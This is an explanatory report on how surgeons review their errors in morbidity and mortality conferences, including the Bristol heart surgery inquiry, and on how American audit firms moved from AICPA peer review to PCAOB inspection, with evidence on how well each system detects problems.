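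Residents presented the cases in 60% of the 25 studies of surgical conferences that Xiong and colleagues reviewed, and a senior doctor moderated in about half. De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming warn in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (2023) that presenting can leave residents vulnerable, since they depend on the senior doctors in the room. Werthman and Steen report in *Design of a Nursing Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (2025) that most American burn centres give nurses little or no part in the conference process, even when the case involves a nursing error.

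The law protects these discussions from use in malpractice claims, as UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* notes. The usual justification goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington refused to let a plaintiff see the minutes of a hospital's review meetings. The court reasoned that doctors would not criticise a colleague's work frankly if their words could help someone sue that colleague. State laws now give similar protection, though its extent varies. They generally protect what doctors say in the review but not the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still sue and hire another expert to interpret the record.

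### Forgivable and unforgivable errors

In the 1970s the sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months among the surgical residents at the University of Chicago. In his book about them, *Forgive and Remember*, he sorted their errors into four kinds, which the Association for Academic Surgery's *Quasi Normative Error* lists as technical, judgmental, normative and quasi-normative. Tying a poor stitch was a technical error, and choosing the wrong operation was a judgmental one. Senior surgeons expected both kinds from residents, who were still learning, and forgave them if the resident reported the error promptly and did not keep repeating it. A normative error was a breach of duty, such as hiding a complication or neglecting a patient, and it could end a resident's career. A quasi-normative error was a failure to follow a particular senior surgeon's preferences.

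Bosk compared the conference to putting on a hair shirt, the rough garment that penitents once wore. Berlinger (2011), in *Resolving Harmful Medical Mistakes*, interprets his account as a religious sequence of confession, repentance and forgiveness. The surgeon who made the mistake describes it to colleagues, accepts extra tasks or closer supervision, and receives forgiveness from a senior surgeon, who also stands in for the absent injured patient.

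Surgeons had a good reason to treat dishonesty as worse than clumsiness. A senior surgeon cannot watch everything a resident does, and if a resident conceals a complication, nobody else can treat it in time. But clumsiness also harms patients, and surgeons who use the conference mainly to test honesty may keep forgiving a candid colleague who operates badly. The person applying the categories also has a lot of discretion. O'Reilly's *Are All Mistakes Equal?*, a chapter in *Just Culture*, argues that technical and normative errors are ways of describing what someone did, rather than kinds of error that exist independently. Two senior surgeons may disagree about whether a missed diagnosis shows inexperience or carelessness.

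Bosk studied one training programme half a century ago, and Russell believes conferences have since become more civil and less concerned with blame. According to The Nation's *Education of a Knife*, Bosk found more broadly that doctors largely policed themselves. They decided which lapses mattered and how to reprimand those responsible, and the public rarely heard about it.

### What doctors say at the meeting

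In *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues measured how openly doctors talked about error. They trained nine residents to observe conferences at four teaching hospitals in the San Francisco area between July 2000 and April 2001. For each of 332 cases, the observers judged whether the patient had suffered an adverse event, whether an error had caused it, and whether the doctors discussed it as an error.

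| | Surgery | Internal medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Cases observed | 232 | 100 |
| Average time per case | 11.7 minutes | 34.1 minutes |
| Share of time spent on audience discussion | 36.6% | 15.2% |
| Share of time spent listening to invited speakers | 0% | 43.1% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 72% | 37% |
| Cases with an error that caused an adverse event | 42% | 18% |
| Such errors that doctors discussed as errors | 77% | 48% |
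| Errors that doctors attributed to a particular cause | 79% | 38% |

Internists spent three times as long on each case as surgeons did, but much of that time went to guest lectures. In both specialties the audience had about four or five minutes to discuss a case. According to UCSF's account of the study, a regular attendee of the surgical conferences would hear an estimated 44 discussions of error a year, compared with 7 at the medical ones. The internists also seemed readier to discuss other people's errors. Four of the ten cases in which they discussed an error involved other specialists, such as radiologists or surgeons, compared with 9 of 80 at the surgical conferences, although ten cases are too few to prove much.

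The researchers suggested that the difference arose partly because surgeons had to present all their deaths and complications, while internists had no such rule. That would explain why surgeons presented more errors, but not why they were more likely to call the errors they presented errors. Even in surgery, the senior doctors leading the discussion seldom said explicitly that they were discussing an error or admitted to one of their own.

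The 48% and 77% are estimates of how often doctors acknowledged an error that an observer could recognise from the presentation. Nobody could count the errors that presenters left out. The observers were residents in surgery and internal medicine, so they may also have overlooked the same kinds of errors as their teachers.

### Cases that never reach the meeting

*Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths* (Hutter, Rowell and colleagues, 2006) looked for cases missing from the general surgeons' conference at Massachusetts General Hospital by comparing it with a register kept under an American College of Surgeons programme. For the register, a specially trained nurse, whose work the programme audited, had examined the records of 1,439 patients, about a quarter of the total for the year to June 2003. The nurse found complications in 28.9% of these patients, whereas the conference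 had reported them in only 6.4% of all patients. The death rate was 1.9% in the register, compared with 0.9% reported at the conference.

The nurse found 28 deaths, and the conference had missed 14 of them. According to The Hospitalist's *Deaths, Complications Missed in Meetings*, the researchers attributed six of the missing deaths to the patient's disease. Another seven patients had died after moving to a medical ward or within 30 days of surgery while being treated as outpatients, and the record of the last death was incomplete. Surgeons may not have heard about a patient who died under someone else's care, and may have seen nothing to learn from the death of a patient with incurable cancer, so this does not look like a cover-up. But the conference is supposed to examine whether the disease or the treatment killed the patient, and if surgeons decide beforehand that it was the disease,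 their colleagues have no chance to disagree.

The conference at the University of Michigan's urology department missed even more. Miller, Filson and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing performance of Morbidity and Mortality Conference and National Surgical Quality Improvement*, checked it against the same kind of register for 2004. The register listed 347 complications in 176 patients. Doctors had reported 47 of the complications (14%), and at least one complication in 44 of the patients (25%). The odds of reporting were about 11 times higher for circulatory complications than for urinary ones, although the small numbers make this estimate very imprecise. Urologists may regard urinary complications as too routine to mention, even though these are the problems they are most likely to cause.

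Doctors may not realise how much their conferences omit. In *National survey of surgical morbidity and mortality conferences* (2006), which covered 34 institutions, 74% of the departments discussed all deaths and 50% all complications, according to attendees. Massachusetts General's surgeons had also considered their reviews rigorous until they saw the comparison.

At the congress where Matthew Hutter presented these results, the surgeon David Flum replied that nobody had really designed the conference to count complications, and that not every death offers a lesson. A teaching meeting can work well with a few well-chosen cases, but a hospital cannot use the number of cases discussed to judge how safe its surgeons are. After the study, Massachusetts General began reviewing its register results at the conference and built an online system for reporting complications under standard definitions.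 De Vos and colleagues describe a weekly meeting at their own hospital, Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, where surgeons review every patient discharged in the previous week, whether or not anything went wrong, so nobody has to decide which cases to bring.

### Disagreement among the doctors present

Colleagues who hear the same case often disagree about whether anyone did anything wrong. *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (2009) reports how surgeons and trainees voted anonymously on 22 cases after discussing them, with about 49 people voting on each. On average, 50% saw some problem with the quality of care, 37% saw a problem with a doctor's performance, and 27% saw one with the hospital's systems.

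The share of voters who saw a problem averaged 50% across cases, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Two voters picked at random would therefore have disagreed about 39% of the time (2 × (0.50 × 0.50 − 0.23²)), compared with 50% if everyone had tossed a coin. So when a single colleague reviews a surgeon's case, the verdict depends heavily on which colleague it is.

Residents were more likely than senior surgeons to see a problem, but senior surgeons were more likely to rate a doctor's care as controversial or inappropriate. The votes don't show whether residents noticed things their seniors had come to accept or mistook normal difficulties for problems. Even among people who saw a problem with a doctor's performance, 72% judged the care appropriate and only 2% called it inappropriate. Since the votes were anonymous, fear of offending a colleague is unlikely to fully explain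 why so few ratings were harsh. Either the care was mostly good or the surgeons sincerely judged one another leniently.

### Do better conferences make patients safer?

Many hospitals have redesigned their conferences, but few have shown that patients benefited. Dermody and colleagues tested Michigan's standard slides by asking people at the conference to rate the presentations, with 127 responses before the change and 61 after it. The average overall rating rose from 4.50 to 4.72 out of 5. The rating for expected improvement in patient outcomes rose more, from 2.88 to 3.78, but it measured only what the audience expected. The rating for corrective actions improved least, from 3.61 to 3.80. The software repair did change care, but one case is not enough to establish that the new slides led to it.

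A few studies have measured what happened to patients. Xiong and colleagues cite an intensive care unit that introduced a conference along with an audit of its patients. Cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000 patients, and deaths from 34 to 24 per 1,000. In another study, deaths fell by 40% over four years after surgeons began rigorously reporting cases according to fixed criteria. Neither study randomly assigned departments to hold conferences, so other changes in care over the same period could also have saved lives. De Vos and colleagues conclude that there is no definitive evidence that conferences achieve their aims, partly because nobody can separate their effect on death rates from the effect of everything else a hospital does.

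A conference is unlikely to change much if nobody acts on it afterwards. Aboumatar, Blackledge and Dickson (2007), in *A descriptive study of morbidity and mortality conferences*, interviewed the people who ran conferences in 12 departments of one teaching hospital. Only a minority considered patient safety an important aim, and the conferences generally did not assign anyone to follow up. *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum* cites a survey in which only half of American internal medicine programmes had a procedure for following up the errors they discussed.

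### Deaths at Bristol

At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, the surgeons' colleagues noticed a problem years before anyone with authority stopped it. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, became worried that heart operations on babies were taking too long and that too many of the babies were dying. He wrote to the hospital's chief executive in 1990 and later collected figures with a colleague. The surgeons had their own figures, but they attributed the deaths to unusually sick patients and the small number of operations. The senior surgeon, James Wisheart, was also the hospital's medical director for part of this time, so a doctor worried about Wisheart's results might have had to raise the concern with Wisheart himself.

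In January 1995 the unit's doctors met to decide whether Wisheart's colleague Janardan Dhasmana should operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday the next day. Bolsin objected, but the group decided to go ahead, and the child died. The hospital then brought in outside experts. In 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, struck off Wisheart and the chief executive, who was also a doctor, and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years.

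For a public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy, which reported in 2001, statisticians compared children's heart surgery at Bristol with that at other English centres, using the surgeons' national register and routine hospital records. Paul Aylin and colleagues, who analysed the hospital records, found that 29% of babies under one who had open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 died within 30 days, compared with 12% elsewhere. The inquiry concluded that 30 to 35 more babies died at Bristol in those years than would have died at a typical centre.

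The surgeons' explanations had been plausible for any one death, or even for a bad year, but much less so once someone added up several years of deaths and compared them with other hospitals' results. The comparison settled whether there was a problem, which colleagues had argued about for years. It did not prove that a particular surgeon had made a particular mistake, and the inquiry also examined how the unit organised its care. Enough figures had existed since the late 1980s to raise the question, but the hospital had no one outside the unit whose job was to examine them.

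### The case for and against secrecy

Supporters of confidentiality say that doctors will not admit mistakes if a lawyer might hear about them. Liu (2005), in *Error in Medicine*, cites interviews in which doctors gave fear of lawsuits as one reason for not disclosing errors. They also mentioned loss of respect and the expectation that doctors should be infallible, and legal confidentiality can do little about those two reasons. In a survey of internal medicine residents that Liu describes, only about half had discussed their most significant mistake of the past year with the senior doctor in charge, and fewer than a third said it had come up at a conference or morning meeting. De Vos and colleagues write that members of a close team may also hold back criticism to avoid offending one another.

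Legal protection may be necessary for candour, but it is not enough. The senior doctors in Pierluissi's study had it and still seldom admitted errors. None of these studies compared how openly doctors speak in hospitals with and without legal protection, which would be a fair test of its effect.

The main argument against secrecy is that it makes patterns harder to see. Suppose a surgeon performs 200 operations a year and loses 12 patients, when a typical surgeon would lose 4. Colleagues who discuss one death a month, and forgive each for a different reason, may never add them up. If the surgeon moves to another hospital, the new colleagues will know nothing about the earlier discussions. American hospitals must report to a national data bank when they restrict a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days because of poor care, and other hospitals must check it before appointing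 that doctor. But a conference discussion does not itself lead to a report, and the public cannot look up doctors in the data bank.

Britain began to publish surgeons' results after Bristol. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes how the heart surgeons' professional society, under political pressure, reported in 2003 whether each consultant met its standard for deaths after a first coronary bypass operation. The society withheld the exact rates and passed any surgeon whose results fell within the 99.99% confidence limits of the national average. This avoided condemning surgeons who had merely been unlucky, but the test was very lenient. If 2% of patients died nationally, a surgeon with 200 operations would expect to lose four patients, but could lose 11 and still meet the standard. *The Guardian* later obtained individual surgeons' death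 rates under freedom of information law and published them.

Published death rates give surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients. Adjusting the rates for how ill the patients were reduces this incentive, but only to the extent that the adjustment is accurate.

Hospitals can keep what doctors say at the conference confidential and still have someone independent count the deaths and complications and compare them with those of other hospitals. Even Codman, who published his own errors in detail, did not recommend that other hospitals print such harsh criticism of their surgeons. He wanted them to publish their results, and thought trustees should have those results audited just as they did the accounts.

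## What happened when audit firms reviewed one another?

From 1977 to 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another's work under a system that their trade association ran. The system lost its remaining credibility when Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a favourable opinion weeks after the collapse of Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients.

In an audit, accountants from an outside firm examine the evidence behind a company's annual accounts and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. Lyke (2002), in *Auditing and Its Regulators*, explains that managers can usually find out the true state of their company, but outside investors take a risk if they rely on the managers' word alone. Investors see the auditor's opinion, but not the working papers that record what the auditor checked. If the company prospers, they still learn little about the audit,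 because even a careless audit would have passed honest accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, acknowledged in its *Framework for Enhancing the Quality of Financial Information Through Improvement of Oversight* (2002) that companies file far more financial information than its staff can meaningfully review.

### How the reviews worked

The reviews began as an alternative to government regulation. In the mid-1970s several large American companies failed unexpectedly, others turned out to have bribed foreign officials, and Congress held hearings on why auditors had given no warning. In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association, responded by setting up a section for firms that audited listed companies. Member firms had to be reviewed every three years. The AICPA created a five-member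 Public Oversight Board to represent the public, funded by the firms' dues. According to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the section eventually had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies.

A firm could choose its reviewer. In *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005), Hilary and Lennox describe three options: a team appointed by the AICPA, an association of accounting firms, or another audit firm. Other audit firms carried out 914 of the 1,001 reviews they studied. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breach of this rule. A reviewing firm also had to have passed its own review. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the Oversight Board as their main client, so that they would see themselves as working for the public. The AICPA refused, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002),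 a report by the GAO, Congress's investigative agency.

Reviewers examined a firm's quality controls, including how it trained staff, supervised audits, decided which clients to accept and kept its auditors independent of those clients. They interviewed staff and read the working papers from a sample of audits, but did not repeat the audits. The Oversight Board warned that a favourable opinion on a firm's controls gave no assurance about any particular audit.

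The AICPA published the reviewer's opinion, any letter listing weaknesses, and the firm's reply, but didn't name the clients whose audits had problems. An opinion was "modified" if the weaknesses were serious and "adverse" if they were very serious. Otherwise it was "unmodified", even if the reviewer had listed lesser weaknesses. Hilary and Lennox call an opinion clean only if the reviewer listed no weaknesses. After a bad review, an AICPA committee could order the firm to have its next review early or to hire a consultant, for instance to check its work before release. Between 1978 and mid-2001, the committee ordered early reviews 55 times and consultants 137 times.

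### Deloitte's review of Andersen

Deloitte reviewed the audit firm Andersen in 1998 and again in 2001, and reported no problems either time. Andersen audited Enron, an energy trader that was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*. Enron paid Andersen about $1 million a week for auditing and consulting, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001).

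In November 2001, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its results to Andersen's managers, Enron announced that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years and the first half of 2001. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Deloitte then extended its review to audits by Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron and which Deloitte had not previously selected. It also examined how Andersen dealt with the kinds of accounting behind Enron's corrections, including energy-trading contracts, separate entities set up for particular deals, and errors that auditors had noticed but let clients leave uncorrected. The Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours supervising the review.

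Deloitte did not examine Andersen's audits of Enron. Plaintiffs had already sued Andersen over them, and the AICPA's rules normally excluded from peer review any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. The rule removed from the sample the audits that investors had most reason to doubt.

Deloitte finished the review in December. It had examined 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. The opinion was unmodified, but not clean in Hilary and Lennox's sense. On 3 January 2002, Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* reported that Deloitte had criticised how Andersen documented some of its procedures and communicated with the directors who oversaw clients' audits. Deloitte also found shortcomings in the letters in which clients' managers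 confirm what they have told the auditors. The Oversight Board's staff agreed that these weaknesses did not justify a modified opinion.

Deloitte may have been right about most of the 240 audits. A large firm can do most of its audits well and still give way to one very lucrative client, and a review that leaves out that client is unlikely to reveal this. Andersen collapsed before it could be reviewed again. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it had given up its licences by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

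Another AICPA committee was supposed to deal with audits that had led to lawsuits. But it did not interview the auditors who had done the work, and only occasionally read their working papers. It relied mostly on public documents and what others at the firm said about the audit. The AICPA's ethics division could discipline individual auditors, but it waited for the lawsuits to end, which generally took two or three years.

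### The end of the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board was in trouble before Enron collapsed. In December 1999 the SEC asked it to check whether the big firms were obeying the rules that keep auditors financially independent of their clients. A few weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at one of them, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found more than 8,000 violations of varying seriousness. In May 2000 the AICPA's section refused to pay for the board's checks. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary and the board's longest-serving member, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years".

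The five largest firms then agreed to a more limited set of checks. But by January 2002 they had still not given the board the documents it requested in July 2001, and the checks never took place. A new charter in 2001 widened the board's powers but capped its regular budget at $5.2 million a year. The SEC's chief accountant at the time told GAO that the SEC's chairman had seen the cap as a way to get the firms to accept a charter at all.

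On 17 January 2002 Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman since August 2001, announced plans for a new regulator. He had discussed them with the AICPA and the big firms but not with the Oversight Board, which had asked to take part. Three days after the announcement, the board voted unanimously to dissolve itself, and it closed on 1 May. Its members compared the decision to an auditor resigning from a client when the auditor can no longer do its job.

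The board's final report is inconsistent about whether the reviews worked. One chapter says that they continued to improve auditing, while a policy paper in the same volume says that people had come to view them as ineffective and "clubby". The board recommended that an independent body inspect the largest firms every year and be free to examine any audit. In July 2002 Congress created the PCAOB to take over the inspection of auditors from their peers.

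### What clients learned from the reviews

The published opinions contained some useful information. Hilary and Lennox compared opinions issued between 1997 and 2003 with the number of listed clients each firm gained or lost over the next 12 months.

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13% | 6% |
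| Unmodified, with weaknesses listed | 507 | −0.3% | 14% | 14% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 5% | 29% |

Two further results make it less likely that clients were leaving bad firms anyway. The opinions had no significant relationship with gains or losses of clients in the 12 months before publication, and clients responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves. In addition, firms with clean opinions were less likely to have audited accounts that the SEC later penalised as misleading.

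These results mostly describe small firms. The median firm in the sample had 25 staff and one listed client, and only seven firms were national. Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen because its review ended during the Enron scandal. They also had only 41 modified or adverse opinions, so the average loss of 6.8% is a rough estimate.

Reviewers gave harsher opinions to firms they competed with. Hilary and Lennox counted two firms as competitors if they had offices near each other or were both national firms. Teams appointed by the AICPA were harsher too, although there were only 14 of them. Competitors may have exaggerated faults to win clients, or other reviewers may have overlooked faults. Hilary and Lennox read the replies that firms sent to the AICPA and found none that disputed the reviewer's findings. This suggests that the weaknesses were real, though some firms may have thought it unwise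 to argue.

Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, surveyed the research and concluded that peer reviews were associated with better audits. Reviewers that competed directly with the firm under review were more likely to give unfavourable opinions, and firms strategically changed reviewers after receiving one, according to Löhlein's summary for general readers, *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it?* (LSE Business Review, 2016). A reviewer who wanted to be hired again therefore had a reason to be lenient, and a clean opinion was weaker evidence of quality if the firm had recently replaced a stricter reviewer.

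Löhlein also found that investors and companies' audit committees did not seem to consider the reports very useful. This is compatible with Hilary and Lennox's results, since about three-quarters of the firms in their sample had no net change in clients. Hilary and Lennox cite a survey in which 28% of audit committees had looked at the opinions before choosing an auditor. Firms tended to get better review results the more reviews they had been through, but Löhlein warns that they may simply have learned to prepare working papers that would satisfy reviewers.

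### Did reviewers miss problems or leave them out?

The best evidence that reviewers left out problems they had found comes from a draft report by SEC staff on reviews among the five largest firms, which the Wall Street Journal described in January 2002. According to *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), CNN/Money's summary of the Journal's article, the firms frequently found serious flaws in one another's audits, yet praised one another in public and often ignored major mistakes in their final assessments. For example, PricewaterhouseCoopers' 1999 review of KPMG found many violations of auditing standards.

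The SEC abandoned the report after Pitt became chairman. Pitt had been a lawyer for all five firms and the AICPA, but CNN/Money noted that there was no specific information that he had cancelled it. The draft's findings are therefore known mainly from press accounts, which do not show how often reviewers left out serious flaws.

The SEC published a clearer example in July 2002. After an investigation had found numerous violations of the independence rules at one large firm, the firm's next review mentioned neither the need for better controls nor its efforts to improve them. The SEC did not name the firm, but cited its own January 2000 announcement about PricewaterhouseCoopers. A reviewer could hardly have failed to notice violations that the SEC had announced to the press. By then the SEC had also become less confident in the reviews. It used to say in its annual reports that they helped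 firms maintain effective quality controls, but it deliberately left this statement out in 1999, 2000 and 2001.

Reviewers could have been lenient without agreeing to protect one another. The expert panel thought the AICPA's standards for quality control were so general that firms with weak practices could pass. A reviewer might therefore find several bad audits and still honestly conclude that the firm's controls met the standard. Reviewers did publicly criticise some sizeable firms. In 2001 Ernst & Young gave a modified opinion to McGladrey & Pullen, a national firm outside the largest five, although none of the substandard audits behind that opinion involved a listed company.

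At the largest firms, there is stronger evidence of a failure to report problems than of a failure to detect them. In Hilary and Lennox's sample, reviewers listed at least one weakness at 55% of firms and gave a modified or adverse opinion to 4%. Nobody planted errors in working papers or had a second team repeat the reviews, so the share of problems that reviewers detected is unknown. The fault in Andersen's case was different, because the rules barred Deloitte from reviewing the Enron audits. More skilled reviewers would not have solved that problem, or made firms more willing to publish what they found.

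## Did independent inspection of auditors work better?

It mostly did. In the studies with the best comparison groups, auditors did more careful work once the PCAOB could inspect them, or after its inspectors had criticised them. Firms also could no longer choose their own reviewers. But these studies do not measure what share of serious deficiencies the inspectors catch, which makes the published inspection results hard to interpret. Between the 2024 and 2025 inspections, the share of audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8%. Before the PCAOB published the lower figure, the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget.

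### How an inspection works

The PCAOB employs its own inspectors, who cannot also work for an audit firm. Listed companies pay for it through a compulsory fee, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, report that the early inspectors averaged 12 years' experience in public accounting. Lennox and Pittman also quote a critic who thought the PCAOB had traded expertise for independence, because the earlier peer reviewers were practising partners and managers with up-to-date knowledge of their clients' industries.

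The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. In 2024 its inspectors visited over 230 firms and reviewed parts of more than 900 audits, according to its *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Estimates of the share of audits they examine each year at the largest firms range from about 2% to 5%.

PCAOB inspectors choose which of a firm's audits to inspect, and the firm has no say. They choose most of them by risk and a few at random, according to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*. Risk factors include the client's industry and size, and whether it has large operations in emerging markets. Min Shen and colleagues found that outsiders could partly predict the choices, according to George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025). They used the SEC's website logs for 2007 to 2016 to see which companies' filings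 PCAOB staff had looked up. Staff looked up the very largest companies almost every year. They also looked more closely at a company when it left a large auditor for a smaller one or lost its finance chief, but not when it lost its chief executive. A model that used only public information came close to matching the PCAOB's searches. KPMG obtained the confidential list of chosen audits from former PCAOB staff.

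If auditors can guess which audits inspectors will choose, they can put more effort into those. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that audit teams did this for their own firms' internal inspections, and that the extra effort made a good rating more likely. If teams did the same for PCAOB inspections, the inspected audits would be better than the rest, but the PCAOB's preference for risky audits has the opposite effect. Nobody can therefore infer the overall quality of a firm's audits from its PCAOB inspection results.

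The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, describes the inspection process in its *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2012). Inspectors tell the firm in advance which audits, and which parts of them, they will examine. They read the working papers for those parts and question the audit team. They may also interview the chair of the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) but do not otherwise contact the client. If the papers do not show that the team carried out a required procedure, the team can explain what it did, but it needs some evidence beyond its own word.

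When discussion does not resolve a concern, the inspectors describe it in a "comment form" and the firm replies in writing. The inspectors then decide whether to include it in a draft report. The firm has 30 days to contest the draft, and the board votes on the final version. After that, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC can decline. If it accepts, it is supposed to overturn a finding only if the finding was "arbitrary and capricious". The comment forms, the drafts and the arguments over them remain confidential.

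Part I of the report is public and describes the deficient audits, but it calls the clients "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on. It also includes the firm's formal response. Part II criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it promotes partners or accepts clients. By law, the PCAOB must keep these criticisms secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. For example, on 1 September 2026 the PCAOB published withheld sections of two reports because the firms had not fixed the problems in time.

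### What a Part I.A deficiency means

The most serious findings appear in Part I.A. A Part I.A deficiency means that, in the PCAOB's view, the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The opinion may concern the client's accounts or its internal controls, which are the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts.

The accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia notes that the PCAOB can issue a finding for poor audit work even when the client's accounts are clean. For example, a retailer might report $50 million of stock, and its auditor might accept the figure from the retailer's own spreadsheet without testing whether the spreadsheet is reliable. Even if all the stock is there, the auditor had no good reason to say the accounts were right, and the inspectors could report a deficiency.

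Inspection findings rarely lead companies to correct their accounts. At the six largest firms, inspectors reviewed 312 audits in 2025 and reported Part I.A deficiencies in 39. Only one of the 312 led a company to restate its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). Restatements were more common in the early inspections of small firms. Lennox and Pittman cite a study in which 22 of 316 inspection reports (7%) disclosed a restatement.

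Audit firms have argued that many findings are disagreements over judgement or complaints about paperwork. The PCAOB replies that it reports a deficiency only when evidence is missing, not when a reasonable auditor might have reached a different view. The small number of restatements cannot settle this argument, because an audit can be careless even when the company's accounts are accurate. How auditors behave after a finding is better evidence.

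### Does inspection improve audits?

American data are poorly suited to testing whether inspection works, because every firm that audits a listed company must be inspected. Researchers have therefore looked abroad. Foreign firms with clients listed in the United States are also supposed to be inspected, but some governments have refused to let the inspectors in.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups of auditors had not differed noticeably before inspections began. The improvement appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator. Governments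 that block inspectors may still differ from others in ways that affect auditing, but to explain these results, such a difference would have had to emerge at about the time inspections started.

The benefit seems to extend to companies outside the PCAOB's authority. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of the companies without a US listing improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditor. Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, found that when a foreign auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries where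 no local regulator inspected auditors. Lenders and shareholders evidently trusted the accounts more, but the amount of capital they provided does not show whether that trust was justified.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked for the same kind of trust among American investors. They measured how far a company's share price moved, over the three days around its earnings announcement, for a given surprise in its profits. A bigger move suggests that investors believe the figures. The PCAOB inspected the largest audit firms first and then took three years to reach all the small ones, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors were still waiting. They compared the large firms' clients with foreign companies traded in the United States. The response to earnings news rose by almost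 20% at companies with large auditors and also rose significantly at those with small ones. Congress had introduced audits of internal controls at the same time, but that reform probably does not explain the result, which was even stronger among companies exempt from it.

In 2009 the SEC worried that auditors were overlooking weak internal controls, because they had been issuing fewer and fewer adverse opinions on them. The PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of internal controls from 2010. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) followed each firm's opinions from 2010 to 2013, allowing for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. Firms were more likely to issue adverse opinions after harsher inspection reports. The predicted chance that a client would receive one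 was 2.0% after a lenient report (the 10th percentile of deficiency rates) and 5.2% after a harsh one (the 90th percentile).

The extra adverse opinions went to clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, which suggests that the auditors had not simply become more cautious and failed more clients regardless of merit. Fees also rose, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work, but the increase was statistically significant only at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

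Aobdia had access to the PCAOB's confidential records, including clients' names and, for the eight largest firms, staff hours. He was a research fellow there at the time, but the PCAOB could not stop him from publishing unwelcome results. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) summarises what he found. In the year after a Part I finding, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client than on clients whose audits had not been inspected, and partners spent 20% more. Two years later the client was less likely to restate its accounts. Hours also rose on other audits by the same partner or office. Because partners' time is expensive, firms would be unlikely to spend it on a missing signature or a harmless difference of opinion.

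Aobdia also found that after an audit passed inspection, the quality of the client's next annual audit fell, and the team was working fewer hours by the year after that. About 72% of inspected audits passed. Passing makes another inspection of the same client less likely in the following year, and a firm may also conclude that it has been doing more than it needs to. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry did not slacken, perhaps because their clients pay for a reputation for good work. Aobdia thought the overall effect of inspection was positive and suggested more random selection to discourage teams from relaxing.

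### Inspection compared with peer review

The clearest advantage of inspection over peer review is that a firm cannot replace a strict inspector. Under peer review firms could, and Lennox and Pittman found that 18 of the 26 firms that received a modified or adverse opinion (69%) had a different reviewer next time, compared with 283 of the 881 firms that received better opinions (32%). Only 64 of the 1,982 peer reviews published between 1997 and 2007 gave a modified or adverse opinion.

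Researchers disagree about which system gave outsiders more information. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports issued from 2005 to 2007 and found no significant link between the reports and changes in firms' clients after allowing for firm size. They allowed for size because larger firms have more audits inspected and therefore more deficiencies reported. Before that adjustment, 21% of firms with no reported deficiencies had a net gain in clients over the next year and 11% had a net loss. Among firms with several deficiencies, 32% had a net gain and 34% had a net loss. Hilary and Lennox had found that clients did respond to peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman attributed the difference to the fact that the PCAOB does not publish criticisms of quality control or an overall grade, both of which were published in peer reviews. They concluded that the public knew less about audit firms under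 PCAOB inspection.

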